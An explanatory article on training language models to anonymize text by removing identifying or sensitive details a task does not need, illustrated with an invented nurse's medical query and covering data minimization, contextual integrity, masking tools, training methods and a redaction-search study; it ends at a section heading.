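# Training language models to remove identifying details while keeping what a task needs

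## The task, its terms and the people who might read the text

Text anonymization means editing a document so that readers can no longer tell who it is about. The usual method has long been to search for certain kinds of words, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and black them out. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead rewrite the whole text, removing details that point to a person or making them vaguer, while keeping what a particular task needs. These models have also made anonymization more urgent, because people now type medical, legal and family matters into services that other companies run. Researchers train models to do this rewriting, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which details the task doesn't need.

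### One request and its details

In an invented example, a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm a 34-year-old nurse at Larkfield Hospital in Austin. I'm pregnant and allergic to penicillin. Which antibiotics are safe for a sinus infection?"

The nurse's request contains no direct identifiers, which are details that point to one person on their own, such as a full name, an email address or a staff number. It does contain several quasi-identifiers, which are details that many people share but that can single someone out in combination. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, count employer, city of residence and date of birth among them. Some of her details are also sensitive, meaning that their disclosure could harm or embarrass her whether or not it helps anyone identify her. For example, a manager could learn of her pregnancy before she has announced it.

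Whether the answer depends on a detail is a separate matter. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends a form of penicillin as the first-choice antibiotic for adults with acute sinusitis. For adults with a penicillin allergy, it lists doxycycline or clarithromycin if they are not pregnant and erythromycin if they are. It has a separate table of doses for patients under 18. The nurse lives in Texas, where her doctor may follow other guidance, but the guideline shows that allergies, pregnancy and age can change a prescription.

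| Detail | Does it help to identify her? | Is it sensitive? | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield Hospital | Strongly, with the rest | Hardly | No |
| Austin | Yes, though the hospital implies it | No | No |
| Nurse | Yes, with the rest | No | No |
| Age 34 | Yes, with the rest | Hardly | Only that she is an adult |
| Pregnant | Yes, with the rest | Yes | Yes |
| Penicillin allergy | A little | Yes | Yes |
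| Sinus infection | Hardly | Mildly | Yes |

Her pregnancy narrows the field of candidates, is sensitive, and is necessary. A rule that removed everything identifying, or everything sensitive, would delete it, and the reply might then recommend doxycycline. The hospital's name is nearly the reverse case. It embarrasses nobody and contributes nothing to the answer, yet it gives away more about who she is than anything else in the message. A good rewrite would be: "Which antibiotics are safe for a pregnant adult with a penicillin allergy who has a sinus infection?" (The original also leaves out something that matters. NICE advises against antibiotics when symptoms have lasted around ten days or less, and the nurse never mentions how long she has been ill.)

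In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) divide a request into spans, each a word or phrase, and mark some as task-essential and others as non-essential but sensitive. They name two errors. Over-disclosure is passing on a sensitive, non-essential span, such as the hospital, and over-removal is deleting an essential one, such as the pregnancy.

### Who the unwanted reader is

How much a rewrite has to hide depends on who will read it and what that reader already knows. Researchers have studied three settings, each with a different reader.

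**A local model in front of a remote one.** A small model runs on the nurse's computer, which she trusts. It rewrites her request, sends the rewrite to a stronger model in the cloud, and combines the reply with her original message to write the final answer. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) named this arrangement Privacy-Conscious Delegation in *PAPILLON*. The unwanted readers are the company that runs the remote model, which may train future models on users' conversations, and anyone who later obtains its records, such as thieves who break into its servers. *PAPILLON* measures leakage by counting the private details that appear in a single rewritten prompt, as though the company knew nothing else about the sender. A real provider often holds an account name, a payment card and months of earlier conversations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward for privacy is weak against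 an attacker who links several requests.

**Text for publication.** If a research group publishes the nurse's message in a collection of patients' questions, anyone can read it at any time and search the web for its details. Pilán and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and they told the law students who marked up the judgments to treat anything on the web as public knowledge, except the judgment itself. The court publishes its judgments in full, so a search for a single phrase would otherwise undo any anonymization. Searching the web to identify someone used to take an investigator hours, but in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) did it with automated agents for one to four dollars a profile. A colleague on the nurse's ward would hardly need to search, because they already know her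 job, her age and perhaps the pregnancy, and would learn only about the allergy.

**Agents that send queries.** An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. It may have access to private files, and its search queries can reveal their contents. In *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), the unwanted reader is a search provider, a proxy server or a browser extension. This reader sees the agent's queries in order, but not its files, reasoning or final answer. Queries can reveal more together than separately, which lawyers and intelligence analysts call the mosaic effect. An agent acting for the nurse might search for "erythromycin in pregnancy", then "Larkfield Hospital sick leave policy", then "night shift nurse sinus infection". Each query is harmless, but the three together come close to her original message. *MosaicLeaks* measures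 leaks of company secrets, such as a retailer's traffic growth, so its figures do not carry over directly to personal details, although the mechanism is the same.

### What a rewriter can do, and how to judge the result

A rewriter can redact, abstract or retain each span. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) illustrates these choices with the place name "New York". Redacting it means deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder such as "[GEOLOCATION]", abstracting it means writing "a city in the U.S.", and retaining it means leaving it unchanged. In the nurse's request, a sensible rewriter redacts the hospital, abstracts "34-year-old" to "adult" and retains "pregnant".

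Utility is how well the task can still be done with the rewritten text, and studies measure it in different ways. Where a question has one correct answer, Zhou and colleagues check whether the model still gets it right. For open-ended requests, they have a second language model, called a judge, compare the reply to the rewrite with the reply to the original. A utility score from a judge is reliable only if the judge compares the replies accurately.

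The two privacy harms to measure are attribute inference and re-identification. Attribute inference is guessing a trait that the text does not state. If the nurse had written "I'm on prenatal vitamins", a reader would infer the pregnancy. Re-identification is linking a text without a name to a particular person. Lermen and colleagues describe it as two steps, profiling the unknown writer and then matching the profile to a known identity, so inferred attributes often help with re-identification. Attribute inference can also do harm on its own, since an insurer that infers a pregnancy has learned something private even if it never finds a name.

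The standard measure for re-identification is k-anonymity, which *K-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defined for tables of records. A release is k-anonymous if each person's information is indistinguishable from that of at least k − 1 other people in the release. If k is 5, for example, each person's information matches that of at least four others. Data holders achieve this by making values less specific or deleting them. *Explaining k-anonymity* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of shortening the ZIP code 02138 to 0213*, which is the same operation as abstracting a span.

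Free text has no columns to count, so *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) estimates k by multiplication. It starts with a population and multiplies by the share of people who fit each further detail, given the details before it. In a made-up calculation for the nurse, Larkfield employs 1,500 nurses, 4% of them are 34, and one in twenty of those is pregnant, which leaves three people. If one in ten has a penicillin allergy, the expected number falls to 0.3, and she is most likely the only one. The rewrite leaves out the hospital, the job and the exact age, so the count starts from a whole country. In the paper, a language model supplies the percentages from memory, and the researchers warn that they have not calibrated these estimates against real population statistics.

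A large k does not always stop a reader from learning facts about a person. Pilán and colleagues imagine a collection in which every case about people of one nationality ends in the same verdict. A reader who knows that a certain person of that nationality is in the collection can infer her verdict without finding her file.

### Two principles for deciding what may flow

The data minimization principle in European law is a short version of the rule. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. People usually cite the principle against collecting too much data, but "adequate" also means that the data must include enough. A request for help choosing an antibiotic would be inadequate if it left out the patient's pregnancy.

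Many of the researchers who build rewriters start instead from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as information flowing in keeping with the norms of its context. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any such flow by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
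- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information flows, such as consent, confidence or a legal duty

Changing one of them can change the judgment. The nurse can properly tell her doctor in confidence that she is pregnant. If the doctor tells her employer, that is a violation, even though the subject and the type of information are the same.

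Huang and colleagues apply contextual integrity to the local rewriter. The user is the sender, the remote model is the recipient, and the transmission principle is necessity for the task. This rule is easy to train on, but it brings contextual integrity very close to data minimization, and Nissenbaum expressly rejects equating the two. She does not presume that information should be withheld, and she classes each flow as either appropriate or inappropriate. Huang and colleagues concede that their version simplifies norms that in practice depend on roles and purposes and come in degrees.

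### Three ways to train a rewriter

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being roughly a word or part of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make some continuations more probable and others less.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a general-purpose model and a set of worked examples. Each example pairs an original, such as the nurse's message, with a good rewrite, and training raises the probability of that rewrite token by token. The method is simple, but somebody has to supply the good rewrites first. It also doesn't weight errors by the harm they could do, so the penalty for leaving in the hospital's name may be little larger than the penalty for a harmless change of wording.

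Each example in preference training holds two rewrites of the same request and a verdict on which is better. The older method trains a separate model to predict these verdicts as a numerical reward, then improves the rewriter through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by that reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains the mathematics. For any given reward, there is a known formula for the ideal model, and under that formula a rewrite's reward is the sum of two terms. One depends on how much more probable the ideal model makes the rewrite than the starting model did. The other is nearly impossible to compute, but it is the same for both rewrites of a request, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. DPO can therefore train directly on the pairs, making the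 better rewrite more probable relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, and it needs a way to score rewrites but no model answers to copy. The model writes several versions for one request (eight, in the experiments of Huang and colleagues), and each version receives a reward. Its advantage is then

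advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four rewrites of the nurse's request score −1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, where the −1 is for a version that still identifies the hospital, subtracting the average (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.75) gives advantages of about −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. Training makes the versions with positive advantages more likely and the leaking version less likely, while limits on each update keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. If all the versions score the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Because training depends on the scores, it won't penalize a leak that the scoring formula misses, however long it runs.

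### Why a search for names falls short

This machinery is necessary because a list of forbidden word types removes either too little or too much. A search for personal names finds nothing in the nurse's message. If the search also covers places and organisations, it removes Austin and the hospital but still shows that the writer is a 34-year-old pregnant nurse. If it covers health terms as well, it removes the facts the prescription depends on.

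The proportions in real documents are similar. In the court judgments, law students working for Pilán and colleagues marked 155,006 mentions of personal information. Only 4.4% were direct identifiers, while 63% were quasi-identifiers. The students left the remaining 32% or so unmasked because those mentions did not endanger the person. Software that masks every date and organisation would therefore remove much that could safely stay, and would still miss a revealing remark about someone's appearance or profession.

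Huang and colleagues tested Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding and masking personal data by type. On everyday requests, most of them synthetic, 89.6% of its outputs still contained at least one sensitive detail that the task did not need. On medical exam questions with irrelevant personal details added, the figure was 1.8%, probably because those details were mostly of the types that Presidio looks for. But masking also lowered accuracy on the exam questions, from 79.5% with the untouched questions to 64.2%.

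A longer list would not fix this, because the same words can be essential in one request and unnecessary in another. Huang and colleagues give the example of a peanut allergy, which matters to someone asking for hiking snacks but not to someone who wants a script for renaming files. People also don't agree on a single correct answer that a programmer could write down. The law students masked 67.9% of the marked items on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points across students.

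Zhou and colleagues asked nine capable language models to decide which details a task needed, and found that the models tended to make details vaguer when they could have removed them altogether. General ability alone does not give a model good judgment about what a task needs, which is a reason to train that judgment directly.

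## Writing the rule for what to remove and what to keep

Before researchers can train a rewriter, they must decide what it should remove. A type-based rule removes every span of a listed type, such as a name or a phone number. A task-necessity rule removes every sensitive or identifying span that the task does not need. Type-based tools are older and cheaper, and the newest ones are very good at finding the types on their lists.

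### Removing listed types

Presidio, Microsoft's masking tool, has an analyzer that finds personal details by combining hand-written rules with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the names of people, places and so on. An anonymizer then replaces each detail with a placeholder that gives its type, such as "PERSON". Using a judge model to check the outputs, Huang and colleagues found private details left word for word in 51.8% of them, because Presidio had missed details such as diagnoses, device names and some identifiers.

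In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a more capable tool of the same kind. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the developers built it from a small generative language model. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that labels each existing token, and let the model use up to 128 tokens of text on each side of a token. They then trained it on labelled examples. The finished model labels a whole text in one pass and doesn't generate any text. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active at a time, and is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so the unmasked text never has to leave the user's machine.

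The filter has eight categories:

- names of private people, including usernames
- personal email addresses
- phone numbers
- street addresses and other specific locations
- web and IP addresses that are private or identify someone
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords

For each token, the model scores 33 possible labels. One marks ordinary text, and each of the eight categories has four, for a token that begins a span, continues it, ends it or forms the whole of it. Picking the best label for each token separately could produce the end of an address with no beginning, so the software uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best-scoring sequence of labels that forms valid spans. Users can adjust this step to catch more personal details, but it then also masks more harmless text.

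OpenAI tested the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large multilingual set of synthetic texts. The filter found 98.0% of the labelled tokens (its recall), and 94.0% of the tokens it masked were correct (its precision). F1, which combines the two, was 96.0%. Many of the apparent errors were mistakes in the benchmark. A second OpenAI model reviewed the spans that the filter had masked but the benchmark had not labelled, and judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal details. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. Leaving those spans out of the scoring raised F1 to 97.4%.

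That review could only find omissions that the filter itself had caught. If the benchmark and the filter both overlooked a name, it still counts as ordinary text, so the true recall may be somewhat lower. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI excluded every type of detail in the benchmark that didn't match one of the filter's categories. The scores therefore measure how well the filter finds details in its own categories, but not whether it has enough categories. It has none for health, jobs or age.

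Performance also depends on the kind of text. On a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, the filter's F1 was only 54.5%, partly because the dataset counts only the asker's own details as personal, while the filter also masks other people's. After further training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, F1 rose to 96.2%. The filter can quickly learn a different policy on whose details to mask, but someone has to choose the policy and label the examples.

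OpenAI reports other weaknesses in the model card. The filter relies heavily on nearby clues. When a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before a detail, recall averaged 86.3% across the categories, but it fell to 58.4% when the detail stood alone. For phone numbers, it fell from 91.9% to 31.8%. The filter also struggles when a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. It can miss uncommon names and initials. Its categories are fixed, so a hospital that wanted to mask job titles would have to train it further. OpenAI warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and recommends human review for sensitive work such as medicine and law.

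The filter can also remove too much. In its release announcement, OpenAI demonstrates it on an email confirming the date of a product launch, and the filter replaces the date with "[PRIVATE_DATE]". A launch date hardly identifies anyone, so by OpenAI's own definition the filter should have kept it. Someone who wanted a chatbot to draft a reply about the timetable would need the date left in.

### Removing what the task does not need

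Huang and colleagues replace the list with a rule that sends a span to the remote model if and only if that model needs it to help with the task. The peanut allergy therefore stays in the request for hiking snacks and is removed from the request for a file-renaming script. A type-based rule must either keep the allergy in both requests or remove it from both, so it gets one of them wrong whatever is on its list.

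The task-necessity rule makes both kinds of error too, though for different reasons. The rewriter removes too much when it fails to predict what the remote model would have used. This is a serious risk because the rewriter is usually the weaker model, and the user wanted the remote model's help because it has more knowledge. The rewriter discloses too much when it misclassifies a detail that is only related to the topic as one the answer depends on.

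The table applies both rules to the nurse's request. The middle column is based on the published definitions of Privacy Filter's categories, not on output from the software.

| Span | Type-based rule, with Privacy Filter's categories | Task-necessity rule |
|---|---|---|
| "34-year-old" | Keep, since an age is not a date | Change to "adult" |
| "nurse" | Keep, since jobs have no category | Remove |
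| "at Larkfield Hospital" | Unclear: an employer, but also a specific place linked to her | Remove |
| "in Austin" | Unclear, though OpenAI counted cities as addresses in its test | Change to "in the United States" |
| "I'm pregnant" | Keep | Keep |
| "allergic to penicillin" | Keep | Keep |
| "sinus infection" | Keep | Keep |

The type-based rule keeps the medical facts only because health is not on its list. If she had added "I'm due on 14 May", the filter might well have masked the date. That would have hidden the stage of her pregnancy, which can affect which drugs are safe.

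The task-necessity rule can remove too much when applied to "Austin". The answer does not depend on the city, but guidance on antibiotics differs between countries. If the rewriter deletes all location information, the remote model may answer from guidance for England. Replacing "Austin" with "the United States" prevents that and still leaves her one of more than 300 million people.

### Hard cases for the task-necessity rule

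The pregnancy is both necessary and identifying, so under this rule the rewriter keeps it. Huang and colleagues build that priority into training by not counting a sensitive span as leaked if it shares words with an essential one. Sometimes the rewriter could avoid the conflict by sending a broader question, such as which antibiotics are suitable for adults with a penicillin allergy, both pregnant and not. The local model would then pick the relevant half of the reply, and the query would not reveal to the remote model whether she is pregnant. But a small local model may not choose reliably enough when the subject is drug safety. Broadening the question also fails for someone with a rare disease who needs advice about that disease, because any useful question has to name it.

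Details about other people are harder to justify sending. One user in the same study writes that their father has schizophrenia, that they are between jobs and using up their savings, and that they want to tell their partner about the father's condition without scaring the partner off. The trained rewriter dropped the job and the savings and kept "my father's schizophrenia". This satisfies the task-necessity rule, because advice on telling the partner depends on what the condition is. But the diagnosis is the father's, nobody has asked him, and the rule provides no way to weigh his interest against the user's. Changing the phrase to "a parent's serious mental illness" would protect him a little better but probably make the advice vaguer.

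Sometimes a user wants to send a detail that the answer does not strictly need. The nurse may have mentioned her job so that the reply would skip the basics and use clinical terms. A strict rewriter would remove it, and she would get a beginner's explanation. If she explicitly asks to keep the detail, there is a good case for obeying, because it is hers to share and, under contextual integrity, consent is a condition that can permit information to flow. Typing it is much weaker evidence that she wants it sent, since people often mention details out of habit. A simple remedy is to show her the rewrite before it leaves her computer and let her restore what she wants. The rewriter could also ask for "an answer suitable for a clinician", which gets her the right kind of reply without stating that she is one.

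The rule can't be applied when the task is unclear. If someone pastes in a long letter from a lawyer and writes "thoughts?", the rewriter cannot determine which details matter. The best response is usually to ask the user, which the local model can do without any loss of privacy because the reply stays on the same machine. Huang and colleagues' synthetic data probably contains few requests like this because of how they built it. One model wrote each request around a chosen set of essential and non-essential details. A different model then sorted the details again after reading only the request, and the researchers kept only the requests on which the two sortings agreed. This gives clean labels but discards many of the requests on which careful judges would differ.

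A more basic objection is that necessity is a poor substitute for contextual integrity, because whether a flow of information is necessary does not settle whether it is proper. If the nurse pasted in a patient's chart and asked for a summary, the remote model would need the diagnosis, but she would still be breaking the patient's confidence. When a patient chats to her doctor about her work, the disclosure is proper even if it is unnecessary. Under contextual integrity, these cases differ because of who receives the information and on what terms. Huang and colleagues fix both in advance. They concede that this simplifies the norms, and they note that their framework does not directly model disputed disclosures, what the recipient later passes on, or norms that depend on the user's wider social life.

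The simplification is still reasonable for the setting they study. The user has no relationship with the remote model that would justify telling it more than it needs, and a computer can check a definite list of necessary spans. The rule suits publication less well, since the readers are unknown and may use the text for many purposes. It also works poorly for agents that write to several recipients on a user's behalf. The rule works best as an upper limit on what to send. Details the task does not need should be left out unless the user asks to send them, and those it does need must still pass a separate test of whether this recipient may have them.

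### What to put in place of a removed span

Once the rule selects a span, the rewriter can delete it or replace it with a placeholder, a more general term, or a realistic invented detail of the same kind.

A placeholder is truthful because it shows that something is missing, but it can damage the meaning. In OpenAI's launch email, the filter turns both Jordan, who receives the message, and Maya Chen, who signs it, into "[PRIVATE_PERSON]". This does little harm in a short email, but a reader of an account of a family quarrel would lose track of who did what. Numbered placeholders solve that problem. Privacy Filter also has a setting that replaces every detected detail with "REDACTED", which hides even the type of detail but makes the text harder to follow. Placeholders are also practical with a remote model, because the local computer can keep a list of what each one stands for and put the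 real names back into the reply.

A general term is also truthful, and the text still reads normally. It works as long as it preserves the distinction the answer depends on. "Adult" does that for the nurse's age. "A drug allergy" would also be true of her, but it isn't specific enough for a model to rule out penicillin. Each general term also slightly narrows the set of people the text could describe, so a rewrite with a dozen of them can still identify one person.

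With realistic substitutes, the nurse might become "a 36-year-old teacher at Brookdale School in Denver". The text reads naturally, and if the rewriter misses a real detail, a stranger cannot easily pick it out from the invented ones. But the remote model will then reason from false details. Doctors often treat pregnancy from the age of 35 as higher-risk, so changing the age by two years could alter the advice. In a published collection, false details would mislead anyone who studied the patients' ages or jobs, and an invented name might belong to a real person. Substitutes are therefore safest for details that don't affect the answer, but with a remote model the rewriter could delete most of those instead. Substitutes make more sense in a published text that has to read naturally, as long as the publisher tells readers about the changes.

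A rewriter can also invent details by accident. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a medical question described a young child who suddenly turned pale and stopped running. The rewrite said the child was "playing with a pet Chihuahua", although the original mentioned no dog. Of the rewrites they examined, 7.2% added a sensitive detail that the original did not support. A check that only searches for the user's real details would miss this error, so the rule should forbid additions as well as leaks.

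### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The companies that run the large remote models publish documents on how those models should behave, and these also cover personal information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition, included a general commitment to safeguarding people's privacy in their dealings with AI. The company published a new edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

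The new edition has a section on how models should use information from earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes its central rule, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using a detail against risks such as the detail being out of date or reaching the wrong audience. The section names contextual integrity as a principle, under which something that belongs in a private reply to the user may be out of place in an email or a shared document.

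OpenAI's example resembles the nurse's situation. A user who told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant now wants a message to her colleagues. According to Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the message is about changing restaurants, and the model must leave the pregnancy out. The decision to omit it depends on who will receive the message, which the task-necessity rule does not consider.

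This comes close to a minimization rule, but unlike the one Huang and colleagues use, it asks the model to balance benefits against risks, so a useful but unnecessary detail may pass. It also governs what the model does with information it already has, so a user who wants to keep the pregnancy from OpenAI itself still needs a rewriter on her own machine.

Cornelißen reports two other instructions from the section that apply to hard cases. The model should state its assumption or ask when a situation is unclear or sensitive, and preferences it infers from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A rewriter following the second instruction would leave the nurse's job in the request if she asked it to, even if it guessed that she wanted privacy.

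It is less clear how much the spec helps in difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they teach little about hard choices. The restaurant message seems open to that criticism, since few people would think of announcing a colleague's pregnancy in it. A harder example would be a colleague who writes back to ask why she wants to change. OpenAI also acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the spec, so the document is evidence of what the company wants rather than what ChatGPT does.

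The January 2026 edition of *Claude's constitution* instead begins with the character Anthropic wants its model to have. The model should be helpful, honest, thoughtful and caring, in the way that a person can have good values and also be very good at their job. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast, between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A model with good character might well keep the nurse's pregnancy out of a message to her colleagues. But a developer training a small rewriter has to decide whether to keep or remove each span, and a rule about necessity is much easier to use for that than a description of character.

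## Finding the least disclosure that still gets the answer

The task-necessity rule depends on knowing what the remote model needs. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, noted that data minimization still lacked a clear definition in law or computing. Zhou and colleagues define it for a single request and find the minimum by experiment. They send a model versions of the request, starting with the most heavily redacted, and stop at the first one that gets a satisfactory reply.

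### The problem as a formula

Many earlier tools trade some privacy for some utility, or seek the best answer within a fixed limit on leakage. Zhou and colleagues fix the quality of the answer first and then hide as much as they can:

maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) over every a in Aⁿ, subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)); a)) ≥ γ

- x is the user's original message.
- n is the number of sensitive or identifying spans that software has found in it.
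- A is the set of actions for a span: retain, abstract or redact.
- a is a list of n actions, one for each span, and Aⁿ is the set of all such lists.
- τ(x; a) is the message after those actions.
- F is the model that answers it.
- R is a step that puts the real details back into the reply, in place of the placeholders and general terms.
- Priv and Util are measures of privacy and utility.
- γ is the lowest acceptable utility.

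Checking the condition for a list of actions means rewriting the message with those actions, sending it to the model, restoring the details in the reply, and measuring how good the reply is. If the reply's quality falls below γ, the list is ruled out, however private it is. The solution is the most private of the remaining lists.

The formula does not specify how to measure utility or privacy. In the experiments, utility is pass or fail. On a multiple-choice question, the model must pick the right option in all five runs. On an open-ended request, GPT-4o passes the restored reply if it covers every key point. Privacy is judged by a small trained model, the comparator, which gives no numerical score but picks the more private of two versions of a message or calls a tie. It matched people's choices on 71% of test pairs.

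With the restoring step, redaction harms the answer much less, since a model can write a letter to "[NAME1]" without seeing the name. The results therefore apply to a local model that redacts prompts before a remote one sees them, but not to published text, where readers see the placeholders.

### The search, step by step

Each span has three options, so a text with n spans has 3ⁿ possible versions. Three spans give 27 versions, ten give 59,049, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The medical questions in the study averaged about nine spans each, and a question with nine spans has 19,683 versions. Testing each version takes at least one call to the answering model.

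The first stage of the search reduces this number by testing each span alone. It redacts the span and leaves the rest of the message unchanged, then tries abstracting the span instead. If both versions fail, the search freezes the span, retaining it from then on. If only redaction fails, the span enters the second stage as an abstraction.

The second stage begins with the most redacted version that the first stage allows. If that version fails, the search creates new ones, each relaxing one span by one step, from redact to abstract or from abstract to retain. The new versions join a queue, and the search next tests the one that the comparator ranks as most private. It repeats this process until a version passes. If none does, it returns the original message.

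Here is the search on three spans from the nurse's request, with invented results. We assume the answering model can identify Larkfield Hospital as being in Texas.

| Test | "Larkfield Hospital" | "Austin" | "penicillin" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redact | Retain | Retain | Pass |
| 2 | "a hospital in Texas" | Retain | Retain | Pass |
| 3 | Retain | Redact | Retain | Pass |
| 4 | Retain | "a city in the U.S." | Retain | Pass |
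| 5 | Retain | Retain | Redact | Fail |
| 6 | Retain | Retain | "a medicine" | Fail |
| 7 | Redact | Redact | Retain | Fail |
| 8 | Redact | "a city in the U.S." | Retain | Pass |

Tests 1 to 6 make up the first stage. Tests 5 and 6 fail because the text no longer identifies which antibiotic to avoid, so the search leaves "penicillin" unchanged from then on. The two remaining spans have three options each, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 versions.

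Test 7 starts the second stage with both places redacted. It fails because nothing indicates the country, and the model answers from English guidance. The search can now relax either the hospital or the city. The comparator ranks "a city in the U.S." above "a hospital in Texas" because it gives away less, and that version passes. The search has taken eight tests instead of 27. It has also shown that the model needs at least one of the two places, which testing spans one at a time would have missed.

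In a longer example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wants help planning a trip from Houston to San Francisco and Yosemite National Park. The version that passes retains "Yosemite National Park", abstracts both cities, and redacts "California" and the two flight dates. Redacting "California" hides very little, because most readers know which state Yosemite is in. It still counts as a redaction, so a high percentage of redacted spans can overstate how much the rewrite hides.

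The search result is an estimate of the minimum, although Zhou and colleagues call it an "oracle". If the comparator always ranked versions consistently, the first to pass would be the most private one that works. The researchers do not assume this, because people's preferences about privacy can be inconsistent too. The judge can also make mistakes. Since the search stops at the first pass, one mistaken pass would end it too early, and each additional version tested is another chance for this to happen.

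The search also can't protect a real user. To judge replies to open-ended requests, it needs the remote model's reply to the original message, so that message has to be sent unredacted. The search is useful for research, either to measure how much people overshare or to produce examples for training a local rewriter.

### How much each model could do without

Zhou and colleagues ran the search with nine answering models on four datasets. ShareGPT (176 messages) and WildChat (139) contain open-ended requests that people sent to chatbots. MedQA (108) and CaseHOLD (110) contain multiple-choice questions about medicine and law. The researchers chose open-ended messages with a clear task and at least three kinds of personal detail. GPT-4o found the spans and wrote the general terms, and every model received the same ones.

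The table gives the percentage of spans treated in each way in the versions that the search returned.

| Answering model | Open-ended: redacted | Open-ended: abstracted | Open-ended: retained | Multiple-choice: redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79.6 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 91.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 79.5 |
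| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 91.7 |
| Exaone Deep (32B) | 60.4 | 17.4 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3 | 11.0 | 69.7 | 32.1 |

GPT-5 could still answer open-ended requests with most of the personal details removed, but masking every detected span often made the task fail. Places were the hardest to remove. On ShareGPT, Zhou and colleagues found that 93.6% of names could be redacted without spoiling GPT-5's answers, compared with only 68.8% of places, probably because many people ask about trips and local matters.

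The researchers conclude that more capable models need less information. The contrast between GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-0.5B fits that, but the models in between don't consistently follow the pattern. Exaone Deep, with 32 billion parameters, tolerated less redaction than Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4.1-nano tolerated more than Claude Sonnet 4. The smallest model's result may also reflect unstable answers more than a need for personal details. If a weak model's replies vary a lot, a rewrite can fail the check even when the missing detail didn't affect the reply. Sending the original request twice and measuring how often the second reply passes would be a good control.

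A separate study with 90 people tested whether the rewrites preserved quality. GPT-4o scored replies out of 10, with the reply to the original message counting as 10. When the search accepted only replies that scored 10, 32.6% of people's judgments favoured the original reply, 30.5% favoured the reply to the rewrite, and 36.8% found them equal. When it allowed a loss of one point, people favoured the original reply by 42.5% to 26.6%. People noticed even a small loss, which supports setting a strict threshold. In the main experiments, however, the judge checked only whether a reply covered the key points. That test may be looser than requiring a 10, so some of the redactions in the table may have made replies slightly worse.

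### Why the multiple-choice figures are hard to interpret

The results for multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence, although they look even better. On MedQA, the search redacted 95.4% of the health details and GPT-5 still chose the right answers. This does not show that a doctor or a chatbot can do without a patient's symptoms.

One explanation is that the answer options reveal a lot about the correct answer. Another is that the models had seen the questions before. MedQA has been public since 2020, and Zhou and colleagues warn that such material may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized a question may need only a fragment of it to answer. Testing GPT-5 on the options without the question would show how much of its success did not depend on the patient's details.

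The researchers also kept only questions that all nine models answered correctly five times out of five. This lets them attribute later mistakes to the missing details, but it favours easy questions, since even a model with half a billion parameters had to get them right. They ran the models at a setting that makes answers nearly identical from one run to the next, so a lucky guess could easily pass all five times. Masking did lower accuracy in Huang and colleagues' test on medical exam questions, which included ones the model got wrong. The nurse has no list of options to offer, so the open-ended results are a better guide to her case.

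### Whether the minimum carries over between models

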